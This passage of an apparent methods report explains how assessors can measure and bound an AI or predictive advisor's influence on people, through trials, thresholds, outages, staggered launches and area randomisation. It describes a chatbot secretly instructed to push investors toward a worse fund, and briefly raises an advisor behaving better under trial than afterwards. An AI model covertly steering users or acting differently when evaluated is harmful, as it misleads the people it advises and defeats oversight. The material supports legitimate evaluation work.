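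But suppose the forecast had no influence and work history itself produced the curve 0.65x + 0.15x². The records would be identical, and the assessor would still report an influence of 0.3. That estimate depends on assuming that the direct effect has no curve, which the assessor cannot test from the records. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues argue that there is no reason to expect features and predictions to have similarly shaped effects. Their argument is less reassuring for a good predictor, because it learned its curves from real outcomes and they may well match those of the direct effect.

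Evaluators can also estimate influence when an advisor gives labels instead of percentages. Suppose the advisor tells everyone with a score of at least 50% that they "will be in work". Jobseekers' prospects improve gradually as the score rises, but the label changes abruptly at 50%. If the employment rate jumps there too, the label probably caused the jump.

The complexity argument and the label argument extend to everyone only if the effects are *separable*, meaning that the outcome is the sum of one part that depends only on features and another that depends only on the forecast. The same change in forecast must therefore help a school-leaver and a veteran engineer equally. The basic version of the complexity argument also requires the forecast's effect to be linear. Random variation requires neither assumption. If separability fails, a threshold still shows the effect, but only for people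 close to it.

Separability is a strong assumption in a safety case, because it rules out in advance the possibility that the advice helps one group and harms another.

When Mendler-Dünner and colleagues simulated each of the three conditions, the models that used predictions did about as well as models trained directly on the new predictor's data. In tests with small neural networks, including the prediction helped once the predictor was more complex than the process generating the outcomes. With only 5,000 records, though, errors grew as the new predictor differed more from the old one. The researchers therefore recommend changing a deployed model in small steps and measuring again after each one.

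These experiments do not validate the method on a live advisor. The researchers wrote the formula for the outcomes, so they knew that the effects were separable and that nothing was missing from the records. An employment service would have to establish both, and it could not check its estimate of α because it would not know the true value.

### Advice from a language model

The theorems cover predictions that are numbers or labels, so applying them to a chatbot's free text is an extrapolation. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a chatbot may recommend logistics to one jobseeker and care work to another who typed the same thing. This creates overlap without a planned trial.

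To use it, the service has to know how likely each recommendation was. It can log everything the model received, then run the same version of the model on that input many times and count how often it recommends each course. In the following example, the chatbot recommends logistics far more often to people with warehouse experience.

| Illustrative group of 1,000 | Received a logistics recommendation | In work | Received another recommendation | In work |
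|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse experience | 900 | 70% | 100 | 65% |
| No warehouse experience | 200 | 50% | 800 | 45% |
| Everyone | 1,100 | 66% | 900 | 47% |

The last row suggests that the logistics recommendation added 19 points. But within each group, where who received it was random, the difference is 5 points. That difference still compares one recommendation with another, not with no advice.

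Two features of real conversations weaken this approach. First, few replies are identical, so the assessor must sort them into categories such as "recommends logistics". If the replies in that category are also warmer or more confident than the others, the estimate will include the effect of their tone. Second, some recommendations are too rare to study. If the chatbot suggests logistics to a certain kind of jobseeker 999 times in 1,000, the service needs about 100,000 such people to find 100 who received something else.

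Influence is harder to estimate in longer conversations. The first reply may be random given what the jobseeker typed, but her next message depends on that reply and on how motivated she is, and the chatbot's next recommendation depends on her message. The final recommendation is therefore related to her prospects. An assessor could analyse each reply given the whole conversation before it, but fewer people have comparable conversations after each turn.

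The most serious errors arise when the log leaves out context the chatbot used, such as a memory of earlier conversations, a retrieved document or a counsellor's note. Two jobseekers who look identical in the records may then have received different advice for a reason that also affects their chances of finding work. Users can cause the same problem by asking for new replies until they see one they like. The log must include every reply, because the one a jobseeker settled on reflects her own choice as well as random variation between replies.

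### A threshold in Wisconsin's schools

Since 2012, Wisconsin has used a Dropout Early Warning System that estimates each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time and labels the pupil as low, moderate or high risk. Counsellors use the labels to decide whom to help first, so a high-risk label is supposed to improve the pupil's chance of graduating on time. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) used nearly a decade of the system's records to examine whether the labels have that effect.

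The system's labels ranked pupils in the right order. About 97% of pupils with a low-risk label graduated on time, compared with 83% of those with a moderate-risk label and fewer than 70% of those with a high-risk label. But the scores consistently understated pupils' chances of graduating. Either successful help for struggling pupils or a badly fitted model would produce that pattern.

To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers used a *regression discontinuity design*, which compares people just above and just below a cutoff. The system adds a margin of error to each score, usually about 3 percentage points either way, and labels a pupil high risk if the whole range lies below 78.5% and moderate risk if the range includes 78.5%. A pupil scoring just under 75.5% therefore usually received a high-risk label and one scoring just over it a moderate-risk label, although their prospects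 were almost the same.

The researchers kept only pupils within 1 percentage point of the relevant cutoff and fitted a separate straight line on each side:

graduation = a + τH + bd + cdH.

Here d is the pupil's distance from the cutoff, and H is 1 for the higher-risk label and 0 otherwise. The coefficient τ is the gap between the two lines at the cutoff, which estimates the effect of the label there.

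| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduating on time | 95% interval | Pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 | 1,888 |
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 | 2,746 |

An effect of 4.8 points would be large. Perdomo and colleagues compare it to moving a pupil from a school at the 35th percentile for graduation to one at the 85th. But the intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect. The results also don't support a tight bound, since the first estimate could not support any limit below about 10.5 points under the equivalence test in the previous section.

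The design includes checks worth copying. The researchers found no bunching of scores on one side of the cutoff, as there would be if schools or pupils had manipulated scores to get a particular label. Pupils on the two sides also had similar attendance, family income and other characteristics. When the researchers halved the width of the band, the estimate for the high-risk label was 5.7 points (interval −4 to 15.5), and when they doubled it, the estimate was 2.4 points (interval −2.5 to 7.3). They regard these results as consistent, and they are, given the wide intervals, but the estimate more than halved as the band widened, so it is not a firm basis for a bound.

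Threshold designs use very little of the available data. The records covered about 215,000 pupils, but fewer than 1% were close enough to the high-risk cutoff to be included in the estimate. Fitting the two slopes also makes the estimate less precise, roughly quadrupling the variance if pupils are spread evenly across the band. The illustrative 2-point bound, which required about 10,700 jobseekers per arm in a trial, would therefore require about 43,000 on each side of the cutoff. If only 1% of jobseekers fell within the band, the service would need records for more than 8 million people.

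The result also applies only to pupils near the cutoff and to the difference between two labels. It does not show what would happen if the state switched the system off. A pupil with a very low score may receive much more help than one near the cutoff, or the school may be unable to help that pupil.

A small effect may mean that few people acted on the predictions. Perdomo and colleagues limited their analysis to districts that logged on at least once a year, but logging on does not show that anybody arranged tutoring. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, mention an earlier experiment closer to the job-search example. It gave randomly chosen caseworkers access to a tool that recommended employment programmes, and the caseworkers largely ignored it. A bound estimated while staff ignored an advisor would not hold once they began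 to trust it.

Perdomo and colleagues also tested predicting from predictions on a live system, using the Wisconsin records. Within any one year the predictor was deterministic, but the state retrained it annually, so similar pupils in different years could receive different scores. They trained one model on pupils' features and another on the features plus the system's scores and labels. On pupils not used to train either model, both had an average squared error of 0.052.

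The researchers do not treat this as proof that the predictions had no influence, because they doubt that yearly retraining created enough overlap. Even with perfect overlap, the test would have been weak. About 11% of pupils receive a high-risk label. If that label raised each one's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, knowing who had it could reduce the average squared error by at most 0.05² × 0.11 × 0.89, or about 0.0002. That change would be hard to detect in an error of 0.052 with a 95% interval of 0.050 to 0.054. To bound the influence, an assessor should estimate the prediction's effect directly, with an interval, instead of testing whether the prediction improves accuracy.

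### Outages

The methods so far compare people who all saw some prediction. When a system fails, its users get no prediction, which allows a comparison closer to the one the assessor wants. An outage also comes without warning, so people have little chance to prepare.

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers and used it to study automated trading on the Ethereum blockchain. Traders there write programs that trade automatically. If the traders rely on AI tools to write code, an outage should delay new programs without disturbing those already running. The blockchain records both, often for the same traders.

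Wu counted the addresses that released a new trading program each day and fitted the model

expected number = exp(a + β₀H₀ + β₁H₁ + β₂H₂ + β₃H₃ + weekday effect + month effect),

where H₀ is the number of hours of AI outage that day, H₁ the number the day before, and so on. The weekday and month effects matter because both outages and programming may be more common at busy times. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of addresses fell to 0.67 times its usual level, or about 5% less for each hour of outage. Two days after the outage it was at 0.66, and on the third day it rebounded. The rebound suggests that outages postponed much of the work instead of preventing it.

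Programs already in use kept trading as before, so a quiet market or a wider internet failure is unlikely to explain the drop. The release of contracts unrelated to trading did not change either. Wu treats this as further support, but AI tools could help people write those contracts too, so it counts as support only if such contracts need little new code.

Studies of investors come closer to advice. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that stock trading volume fell significantly during ChatGPT outages, and fell more for companies with fresh news, where investors had most reason to consult it. The drop in volume does not show whether ChatGPT had steered investors towards particular shares. On that question, WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that small investors' trades began to follow the researchers'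 measure of "AI sentiment" after ChatGPT's release, and that this alignment fell away during outages.

The uncertainty in a bound depends more on the number of outages than on the number of trades. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) identifies 21 full ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. Millions of trades may take place during those outages, but trades in the same outage share the same news and market mood. With only 21 outages, a few unusual days could change the result.

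The employment service could use an outage of the advisor to see whether fewer people enrol in the courses it usually recommends. If only the display fails and the model keeps running, the log will also contain advice that nobody saw during the outage. But an outage of a few hours cannot show the effect on employment six months later, because jobseekers will read the advice the next morning.

Outages can also make an advisor's influence look too small. Some users switch to another chatbot, which narrows the exposure gap, and Wu notes that blockchain records do not show who did so. Others keep following advice they have already absorbed. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down. A jobseeker persuaded by the advisor to train for warehouse work will not change her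 mind just because the website is offline. A small change during an outage therefore cannot set an upper limit on the influence that has built up since launch.

### Bans and staggered launches

When Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023, users there lost access for longer than in a typical outage, while people in other countries kept theirs. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared programmers in Italy and elsewhere on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It used *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected one. This removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a shared public holiday. Italian users became less likely to release software in the first two business days of the ban, but soon recovered. The study found no systematic effect on the total activity of users who belonged to organisations,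 so a researcher who recorded only that might have concluded that the ban changed nothing. Programmers may have recovered quickly because they didn't need ChatGPT much, or because they found a way round the ban.

A service can apply the same method to its own launch if some job centres receive the advisor before others.

| Illustrative job centres | In work at six months, before January | In work at six months, after January | Change |
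|---|---|---|---|
| North, launched in January | 44% | 50% | +6 points |
| South, not yet launched | 46% | 49% | +3 points |

The estimated effect is 6 − 3, or 3 points. This is correct only if the northern centres would also have improved by 3 points without the advisor. They may not have if managers launched the advisor first where staff were keenest or where a large employer was about to open. Liu and colleagues warn that organisations often introduce predictive systems alongside other reforms. For example, pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state adopted algorithmic risk assessment, but wider changes in how prosecutors work make it hard to attribute such falls to such tools.

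Repeating the analysis for a date when nothing happened is a useful check. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), another study of the Italian ban, did this with dates in April 2022, a year before the real one. If the employment service found a 3-point "effect" on a date with no launch, it would know that outcomes at the northern and southern centres had already been diverging. Passing this check makes the assumption more plausible, but it cannot rule out the effect of something else that happened in the same month as the launch, such as a factory opening.

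The number of job centres limits precision much as the number of outages does. Suppose local events typically move a centre's employment rate by 3 points between the two periods. With 20 centres in each group, the standard error is 3 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 0.95 points, and the 90% interval extends about 1.6 points on either side of the estimate. Adding jobseekers at the same 40 centres would barely narrow the interval. The estimate would have to be within about 0.4 points of zero to support a 2-point bound.

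Businesses often launch gradually too. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of an AI assistant introduced in stages across a large customer-support operation. Comparing centres that launch at different times can understate an advisor's influence if that influence grows over time. Suppose the advisor adds 3 points to employment in its first six months and another 3 in the next six, and that the northern centres launch in January and the southern centres in July. Between July and December, employment rises by 3 points in both regions because of the advisor. Subtracting one rise from the other gives zero, although the advisor has raised employment in both places. The service can avoid this error by comparing newly launched centres only with centres that have not yet launched, but then the last centres to launch have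 nothing to be compared with.

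## Measuring influence that spreads to other people or appears late

The methods described so far assume that the advice given to one jobseeker does not affect another's outcome. A *spillover* occurs when it does, for example because jobseekers compete for the same vacancies or tell their friends what the advisor recommended. An ordinary trial, which randomises individuals, can then show a large influence when overall employment has not changed, or almost none when it has changed a lot.

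Suppose 200 people are looking for work in each of two towns, and 100 in each town would find it if nobody had the advisor. The employment service shows the advisor's advice to a random half of the jobseekers. In Town A, employers have exactly 100 vacancies and will fill them all in any case. The advised half apply sooner and get 60 of the jobs, leaving 40 for the other half. Town B has plenty of vacancies, so the advice helps ten more people in the advised half find work, and the tips they pass on help eight more in the other half.

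| Illustrative town | In work, advised arm | In work, withheld arm | Difference between arms | In work, both arms | In work if nobody had the advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: advised people take others' jobs | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | +20 points | 100 | 100 |
| B: advised people pass on tips | 60 of 100 | 58 of 100 | +2 points | 118 | 100 |

In Town A, half of the 20-point difference comes from jobs that advised people gained, and the other half from jobs that unadvised people lost. In Town B, the advisor raised employment by 9 points, but an assessor who repeated the trial in enough similar towns would confidently put its influence below 5 points.

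The withheld arm is misleading in both towns because its members live among people who have the advisor. Let p₁(s) be the employment rate among advised people when a share s of jobseekers get the advice, and p₀(s) the rate among the others. The ordinary trial estimates

p₁(s) − p₀(s),

which is the effect of changing one person's advice while everyone else's stays the same. But the effect of deploying the advisor to everyone is

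p₁(1) − p₀(0),

which compares a town where everyone has the advice with a town where nobody does. In Town A this is zero, since 200 advised people would still be competing for 100 jobs.

### Randomising whole areas

To estimate p₀(0), the service needs some areas where nobody gets advice. It can randomly choose half of its job-centre areas, launch the advisor for everyone in them and for nobody in the rest, then compare employment. The records should cover everyone looking for work in each area, because the people who lose out may not be registered with the service.

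This design needs many more people. Jobseekers in the same area depend on the same employers, so a second jobseeker from one area adds less information than a jobseeker from somewhere new. With k people in each area, the required sample grows by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ.

Here ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between areas. If the average employment rate is 50%, a ρ of 0.01 means that an area's rate typically differs from the average by about 5 percentage points.

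The illustrative 2-point bound required 10,700 people per arm when the service randomised individuals. If the service instead randomises areas of 500 jobseekers each, and ρ is 0.01, the design effect is 5.99, so it needs about 64,100 people per arm, in 128 areas. Recruiting more people in each area cannot reduce the number of areas below 107 per arm, because an area never provides more information than 1/ρ independent people, which is 100 here. The service can reduce the number of areas it needs by matching similar areas before randomising them, or by adjusting for each area's pre-launch employment rate.

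The design also assumes that influence does not cross between areas. If advised people take jobs in a neighbouring area that lacks the advisor, the comparison counts each job as both a gain in one area and a loss in the other. If they pass tips to people in that area, the measured difference between the areas shrinks. Larger areas reduce both problems, but there are fewer of them to randomise.

### Varying the share of people advised

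A comparison of whole areas shows the total effect but not who gained and who lost. A *two-stage* design can show both. The service first randomly chooses what share of jobseekers to advise in each area, then randomly chooses which jobseekers in that area to advise.

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) uses this design to study a French job-search programme. Private agencies gave unemployed graduates under 30 a personal caseworker, and the government paid the agencies partly by results. The researchers sorted 235 local labour markets into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned the five areas to offer the programme to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of eligible graduates, one area at each level. For their main analysis, they checked whether 11,806 people who were not in work at the start had a stable job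 eight months later, meaning a permanent contract or one lasting at least six months.

| Comparison | Difference in share with a stable job |
|---|---|
| Offered the programme, compared with others in the same areas | +2.5 points |
| Not offered it, compared with people in areas without the programme | −2.1 points |
| Offered it, compared with people in areas without the programme | +0.4 points |

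An ordinary trial in the programme areas would have shown only the apparent gain in the first row, most of which came from the losses in the second row.

Only 43% of the unemployed people who were offered the programme joined it, so the effect on participants was larger. Crépon and colleagues estimate that for every 1,000 participants, 36 found stable jobs because of the programme. But those areas also had about 2,300 eligible people who did not take part, and a loss of 2.1 points among them means about 48 missed out on a job. Ignoring spillovers would have produced an estimated gain of 57 jobs instead of a net loss of 12. The researchers warn against taking the net loss literally, because the data are also consistent with no net effect.

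The evidence for displacement is only suggestive. The 2.1-point loss is statistically significant only at the 10% level. When the researchers analysed men and women separately, they found clear losses only among men, which they had not expected and could not fully explain. They also could not show that displacement grew with the share of graduates offered help. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young jobseekers, so raising the share of graduates offered help from 25% to 75% raised the share of all young jobseekers offered help by less than 10 points. Less educated workers, whom the study did not follow, may also have lost out.

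Displacement was much worse where jobs were scarce. It reached 7.7 points in areas with high unemployment, among people who entered the study as the 2008 recession approached. The researchers could not detect any elsewhere. A trial of the job-search advisor during a hiring boom could therefore miss the displacement that the same advice would cause in a recession.

A Danish experiment tested something closer to an AI advisor. Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, studied all 92,098 people receiving unemployment benefit in Denmark on a day in March 2019. They had to visit a government website every week. The website showed some of them how many vacancies there were in the occupations they were looking for. It recommended new occupations to others, based on the moves similar workers had made. A third group saw both, and a control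 group saw general information about the site. The share of jobseekers given advice was zero in 10 of the country's 98 municipalities, 60% in 44 and 90% in the other 44.

Comparing all advised jobseekers with all unadvised ones showed little effect. Over a year, people who saw vacancy numbers worked 2.2% more hours than the control group, and the other two groups did not clearly differ from it. But where fewer than half of local jobseekers had advice, vacancy numbers and recommendations each raised hours and earnings by about 8.5% to 9.5%. The gain disappeared where more than three-quarters had advice.

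Unlike in France, jobseekers without advice did no worse when many others had it, and may even have done slightly better. The advised jobseekers lost out instead. Those with similar profiles received similar advice, so where many had it, they competed with each other. Their application records support this explanation. A popular AI advisor could cause the same crowding, since it too may send similar people to the same vacancies.

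A small pilot could therefore make advice look very effective when a national launch would barely raise employment. Conversely, a trial in an area where 90% of people had the advice might find almost no difference between the arms and miss how strongly the advice affects people when few others have it.

The Danish estimate for places with little advice is less certain than the size of the study suggests. Altmann and colleagues measured the share of people who received advice in each person's own municipality and the ones bordering it. Any municipality that gave advice gave it to about 60% of people or more, so an advised person could have a local share below half only by living next to one of the ten municipalities that gave none. The large gains therefore come from a few parts of the country. The researchers did find that jobseekers in these places had outcomes similar to those elsewhere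 a year before the experiment. The recommendations also raised the share of applications going to recommended occupations by only 0.6 percentage points in the first four weeks, which seems a small change to produce a 9% rise in earnings.

Two-stage trials still assume that influence does not spread from one area to another. They also divide the areas into several groups, which leaves fewer areas for each comparison. Even with 235 areas, the French study could not establish how displacement changed with the share of people offered help.

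### Switching advice on and off

A service with too few areas can randomise periods of time instead. Ride-hailing companies call this a *switchback* experiment. Each week, the employment service randomly turns the advisor on or off for the whole country, and later compares the weeks with and without it. Because everyone has the same access in a given week, the comparison includes the effects people have on each other.

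The design assumes that the influence ends when the service switches the advice off. Suppose logistics jobs attract 20% of applications without the advisor and 30% with it. If half of the effect persists through the weeks without advice, logistics jobs will get 25% of applications in those weeks, and the trial will measure an influence of 5 percentage points instead of 10. The service can discard data from the first few days after each switch, but this helps only if people's habits fade within those days.

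Comparing time periods also reduces precision, as comparing areas does. A year has only 52 weeks, and adding more jobseekers to each week will not stop a public holiday or a large factory closure from distorting the results. If influence does not spread between regions, the service can get more periods to compare by switching different regions at different times. But it cannot use a weekly switchback to measure employment six months later, because by then every jobseeker will have lived through many weeks under both conditions.

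### Influence that appears late

The French programme's effect on employment had disappeared after 12 months. It helped some people find work sooner, while others took longer. In Denmark, the simple comparison showed that occupational recommendations raised earnings by 2.4% over the first six months, but after a year the difference was no longer statistically significant. The effect of vacancy numbers grew over the same period. An assessor who stopped at six months would have misjudged both kinds of advice, which is one reason a bound must state its time span.

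Some outcomes, such as the course of a career, take many years to observe. Assessors can instead use a *surrogate*, a short-term outcome that stands in for a long-term one. Suppose past records show that 80% of people in work at six months are also in work three years later, compared with 40% of those out of work at six months. If the advice raises employment at six months from 54% to 62%, as in the earlier illustrative trial, the predicted effect after three years is

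(0.62 − 0.54) × (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.032,

or a gain of 3.2 points.

This calculation assumes that the advice affects later employment only by changing who is in work at six months. But the advisor might steer people into jobs that don't last. If only 70% of the advised people in work at six months were still in work after three years, with the other rates unchanged, the overall employment rate would be 58.6% in the advised arm and 61.6% in the withheld arm. That would be a loss of 3 points instead of the predicted gain of 3.2 points.

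The French programme relied on a similar assumption when it paid agencies for clients who signed a contract of at least six months. Crépon and colleagues did not find that a first job helped people get a permanent one, although supporters of such programmes often argue that it does. To check a surrogate, the service should follow at least some of the people in its trial until the long-term outcome is known. It should repeat the check when the advisor changes, because a new version might steer people towards different jobs.

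Influence can also build up as people come to rely on the advisor. Someone who has let it choose her vacancies for two years may have stopped asking former colleagues about jobs. Suppose 50% of people who have had the advisor for two years find work, 45% of those who have never had it, and 40% of those who lose it after two years. Comparing current users with people who have just lost access gives an effect of 10 percentage points, but this includes the harm of taking the advisor away. The effect is 5 points when current users are compared with people who never had it. To separate these effects, the service must begin its holdout before people first use the advisor, and may also need a group that loses access later.

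A long-running holdout can become unrepresentative even if the service chose it at random. In the following example, each arm starts with 500 people who can easily find work and 500 who will struggle. The advice helps some of the first group find work in the first six months and then has no effect.

| Illustrative figures | Advised arm | Withheld arm |
|---|---|---|
| Find work in the first six months | 550 | 500 |
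| Still looking: easy to place | 50 | 100 |
| Still looking: hard to place | 400 | 400 |
| Find work in the next six months | 120 | 160 |
| Share of those still looking who find work | 27% | 32% |
| Total who have found work after a year | 670 | 660 |

In both arms, 80% of the easy-to-place people and 20% of the others find work in the second six months. But the advised arm has fewer easy-to-place people left, so an assessor looking only at people still registered would conclude that the advice had become harmful. The service should keep counting everyone it originally assigned, including people who have left. It should also assign newcomers at random, because a holdout chosen two years ago will not represent people who have just lost their jobs.

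As more people use the advisor, spillovers also make a standing holdout less reliable as evidence of what would happen if nobody had it. If people in the holdout increasingly hear the advice from friends, the measured influence will fall even if the real influence is growing. A few areas entirely without the advisor would reveal this, but the service would have to justify withholding the advisor from them for years.

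### After the model changes

If a developer updates an advisor every month, a six-month trial will produce results about a version that nobody uses any more. Those results are still useful if the assessor can work out how much the updates might matter.

As the previous section explained, replacing the advisor makes predictions based on people's features alone less accurate. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* also shows how much their average squared error grows. If each extra point of forecast adds α points to the outcome, and the predictions were as accurate as possible for the old version, the error rises by

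α² × average of (new forecast − old forecast)².

For other common measures of error, the increase lies between two fixed multiples of this quantity. Doubling either the strength of the influence or the size of the update quadruples the increase. The increase is zero only if the forecasts have no influence or the two versions give everyone the same forecast.

The service can measure the gap between the forecasts before it launches the new version, by running that version silently on current users. If α is at most 0.4 and the forecasts differ by 10 points, the update could change each person's chance of finding work by up to 4 points. A trial that limited the old version's average effect to 2 points would then support a limit of only 6 points for the new one, until the service runs another trial. (All these figures are illustrative.)

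The average gap can be small even when a few people see large changes. If the forecasts change by 40 points for 5% of jobseekers and stay the same for everyone else, the average squared gap is smaller than if every forecast had changed by 10 points. But the update could change that 5%'s chances of finding work by 16 points. The service should therefore compare the forecasts within groups as well as overall. The formula also assumes that α stays the same, which may be wrong if the new version's advice is worded more persuasively.

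### When users fulfil predictions and the population negates them

Developers often retrain a model on data from the people who have been using it. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, ask what a developer can conclude about a whole population when the model has already influenced the sample used to train it. They first limit how far repeated retraining can move the sample's data from where they started. In the simplest version of their result,

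distance after T rounds ≤ (1 + r + r² + … + r^(T−1)) × w × D.

w is the largest share of the sample that reacts in any round, and D is the largest possible distance between two people's data. The number r reflects how strongly the data respond to the model and how strongly the retrained model responds to the data. If r is 0.5, the sum in parentheses never reaches 2. After ten rounds, the sum is 10 if r is 1 and 1,023 if r is 2. In the last case, the formula no longer gives a useful limit even if only 1% of people react in each round.

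They then consider a model that influences both the sample and the population. Their assumptions limit how many people react and how strongly, but not in which direction, so in the worst case the sample's reactions make the predictions come true while the population's reactions make them fail. Their example is a navigation app that looks accurate in testing because its test users in San Francisco do what it predicts, but performs badly after launch because drivers across the wider Bay Area do the opposite.

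This is a mathematical worst case, and the researchers did not observe it. But competition for jobs could produce a similar result, even if the pilot users are a random sample of the people who later get the advice. Suppose an advisor tells 100 pilot users that they have an 80% chance of getting a care job, and the area has 200 such vacancies. If all 100 apply, 80 might be hired, and the forecast would look excellent. If the service then gives 2,000 people the same forecast and they all apply, at most 200 can be hired, or 10%. The Danish experiment found a milder form of this problem, in which advice helped people when few had it but stopped helping when most did.

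Rodemann and colleagues illustrate their results with German employment records. In a sample of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs, 1,816 (3%) had a change in at least one recorded feature within 14 days, which the researchers treated as a reaction to a model that predicted who would stay unemployed. Even if the wider population did not react at all, they could guarantee only, with 95% confidence, that the retrained model's error there would exceed its error on the sample by no more than 0.30. A gap of 0.30 would be large, because giving everyone a 50% forecast produces an error of about 0.69 on the same scale. Random sampling accounted for 0.01 of the limit, and the reactions in the sample accounted for the other 0.29.

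The calculation does not show how German jobseekers respond to predictions, because the records included no predictions. The researchers also simulated a policy that gave job training to between 1% and 50% of people, assuming the training always worked. The more people it helped, the weaker the guarantee became. They call this a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

They recommend using the first version of the model, trained before anyone reacted to it, because it has the strongest guarantee. Data from later rounds are still useful for estimating how many people in the population will react. In the German example, a reaction rate of 3.0% in the sample would put the population's rate below about 3.1% with 95% confidence. But this assumes that people react at the same rate when everyone has the model as when only a sample does. The employment service could test this by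 giving the advisor to everyone in a few randomly chosen areas before launching it nationally.

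## Testing how far an advisor could steer people

The trials described so far measure the effect of the advice people received. The same advisor could have a much larger effect with different advice. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that the employment service finds that showing its recommendations raises enrolment with one course provider by 2 percentage points. The advisor had no reason to favour this provider during the trial. If the provider later starts paying for enrolments and a developer adds one line to the advisor's instructions telling it to favour that provider, the effect could be 20 points, and the assessor could not have predicted this from the trial result.

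The assessor doesn't need to test how far the advisor could steer people if the safety case covers only one version of the advisor with fixed instructions, and every change triggers a new trial. Otherwise, the safety case also has to address performative power, the largest average change in people's outcomes that the operator could cause by changing the advisor's outputs. Performative power matters most when somebody would profit from steering people, or when the operator can rewrite the instructions without telling anyone. It also matters if the advisor might behave better during a trial than afterwards.

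### The same chatbot with opposite instructions

An experiment on investment choices shows how much the two quantities can differ. For *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) recruited 4,198 people online and kept 3,700 in their final sample. Those who played investors first decided how much of 100 units of experimental money to put into an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same fictitious index. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3%.

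Someone who pays in x units each period ends up with an amount proportional to (x − 2) × 0.91 from the first fund and (x − 6) × 0.97 from the second. These are equal when x is about 66.7, so the first fund is better for anyone paying in up to 66 units and the second is better for everyone else, however the index performs. It was hard for investors to spot which fund was better for them.

Some investors chose alone, and others consulted a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The researchers instructed the chatbot to promote one of the two funds, picked at random, but gave it no persuasive tactics and did not tell the investors about the instruction. Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund.

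| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted it | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted the worse one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
| Chatbot presented as the investor's bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
| Another participant, paid by commission | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |

If a bank deployed this chatbot to promote the better fund, a trial that withheld the advice from some investors would show that the advice raises the share of good choices by about 23 percentage points. But the bank could lower that share by about 53 points by reversing one instruction, which would change the decisions of at least 53% of investors. With roughly 300 people in each group, the 95% interval for that drop is about 46 to 59 points.

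If the bank instead had the chatbot promote each fund half the time, about 61% of investors would choose the better fund, 3 percentage points fewer than with no advice. An ordinary trial might find no clear effect, even though the chatbot would be moving a large share of investors toward each fund. Testing the model's accuracy would not have revealed the danger either, because the same model answered correctly in 99% of 1,000 cases when the researchers asked it neutrally which fund was better.

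Knowing more about finance gave people only limited protection against misleading advice. *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (University of Bayreuth, 2026) reports that investors who chose larger amounts tended to be more financially literate. More than 87% of them picked the better fund on their own, but fewer than half did when the chatbot gave misleading advice. Among investors who chose smaller amounts, good advice raised the share who picked the better fund from about 28% to more than 74%. Good and misleading advice may therefore have their largest effects on different people.

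### Rearranging search results

Greubel and colleagues could write their chatbot's instructions. Outside researchers can rarely do this with a commercial system, but they can sometimes change what its users see. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, did so with a Chrome extension called Powermeter. Whenever a participant searched on Google or Bing, Powermeter hid the page, typically for about 40 milliseconds, while it selected an arrangement at random. It might leave the page unchanged, swap two of the top three results, or hide the advertisements and shopping boxes. It saved the arrangement so that reloading the page would not change the order.

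The extension ran while 85 people did their everyday searches between September 2023 and January 2024. The participants made 56,971 clicks, of which the researchers kept 45,625. The researchers discarded each person's first four days because people may behave differently when they have just joined a study.

On Google, people clicked the usual first result in 43% of cases when it stayed in place and 24% when Powermeter moved it down one position, a loss of 19 percentage points, or 44% of its clicks. Moving it down two positions reduced its click rate by 27 points. Whichever result came first got the most clicks, but Google's usual first result got more clicks there than its replacements did, so people also paid some attention to relevance. The loss was largest for searches where Google normally showed a shopping box, which made up 3.2% of the data. In those searches, moving the first result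 down one position and adding advertisements and boxes removed 66% of its clicks.

Rearranging results involves no false statements or arguments, so checking only whether an advisor's claims are true would miss this kind of steering. A job-search advisor that lists one provider's courses first could have a similar effect.

The researchers had contacted the participants personally, so the sample may not be typical. But moving a result down two positions caused a loss similar to one the European Commission had reported for the UK. Larger changes would have been difficult to test because users notice when results get worse. An earlier experiment on Bing, part of the Commission's case against Google, ended after a week for that reason.

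Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also sketch how an investigator might use these results. Suppose 80% of a shopping site's visitors from search engines come through Google, 70% of those arrive while the site ranks first or second, and rearranging the page could remove about 60% of such visits. Google could then influence 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about a third, of the site's search traffic. The same calculation applies to an advisor, whose influence on a population depends on both how many people it reaches and how strongly it affects them.

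### From one experiment to a lower limit

Hardt and colleagues had previously used a three-step argument to derive a lower limit on performative power from the effect of an item's position.

1. The operator could swap the first two items for every user, so its performative power must be at least as large as the effect of this swap.
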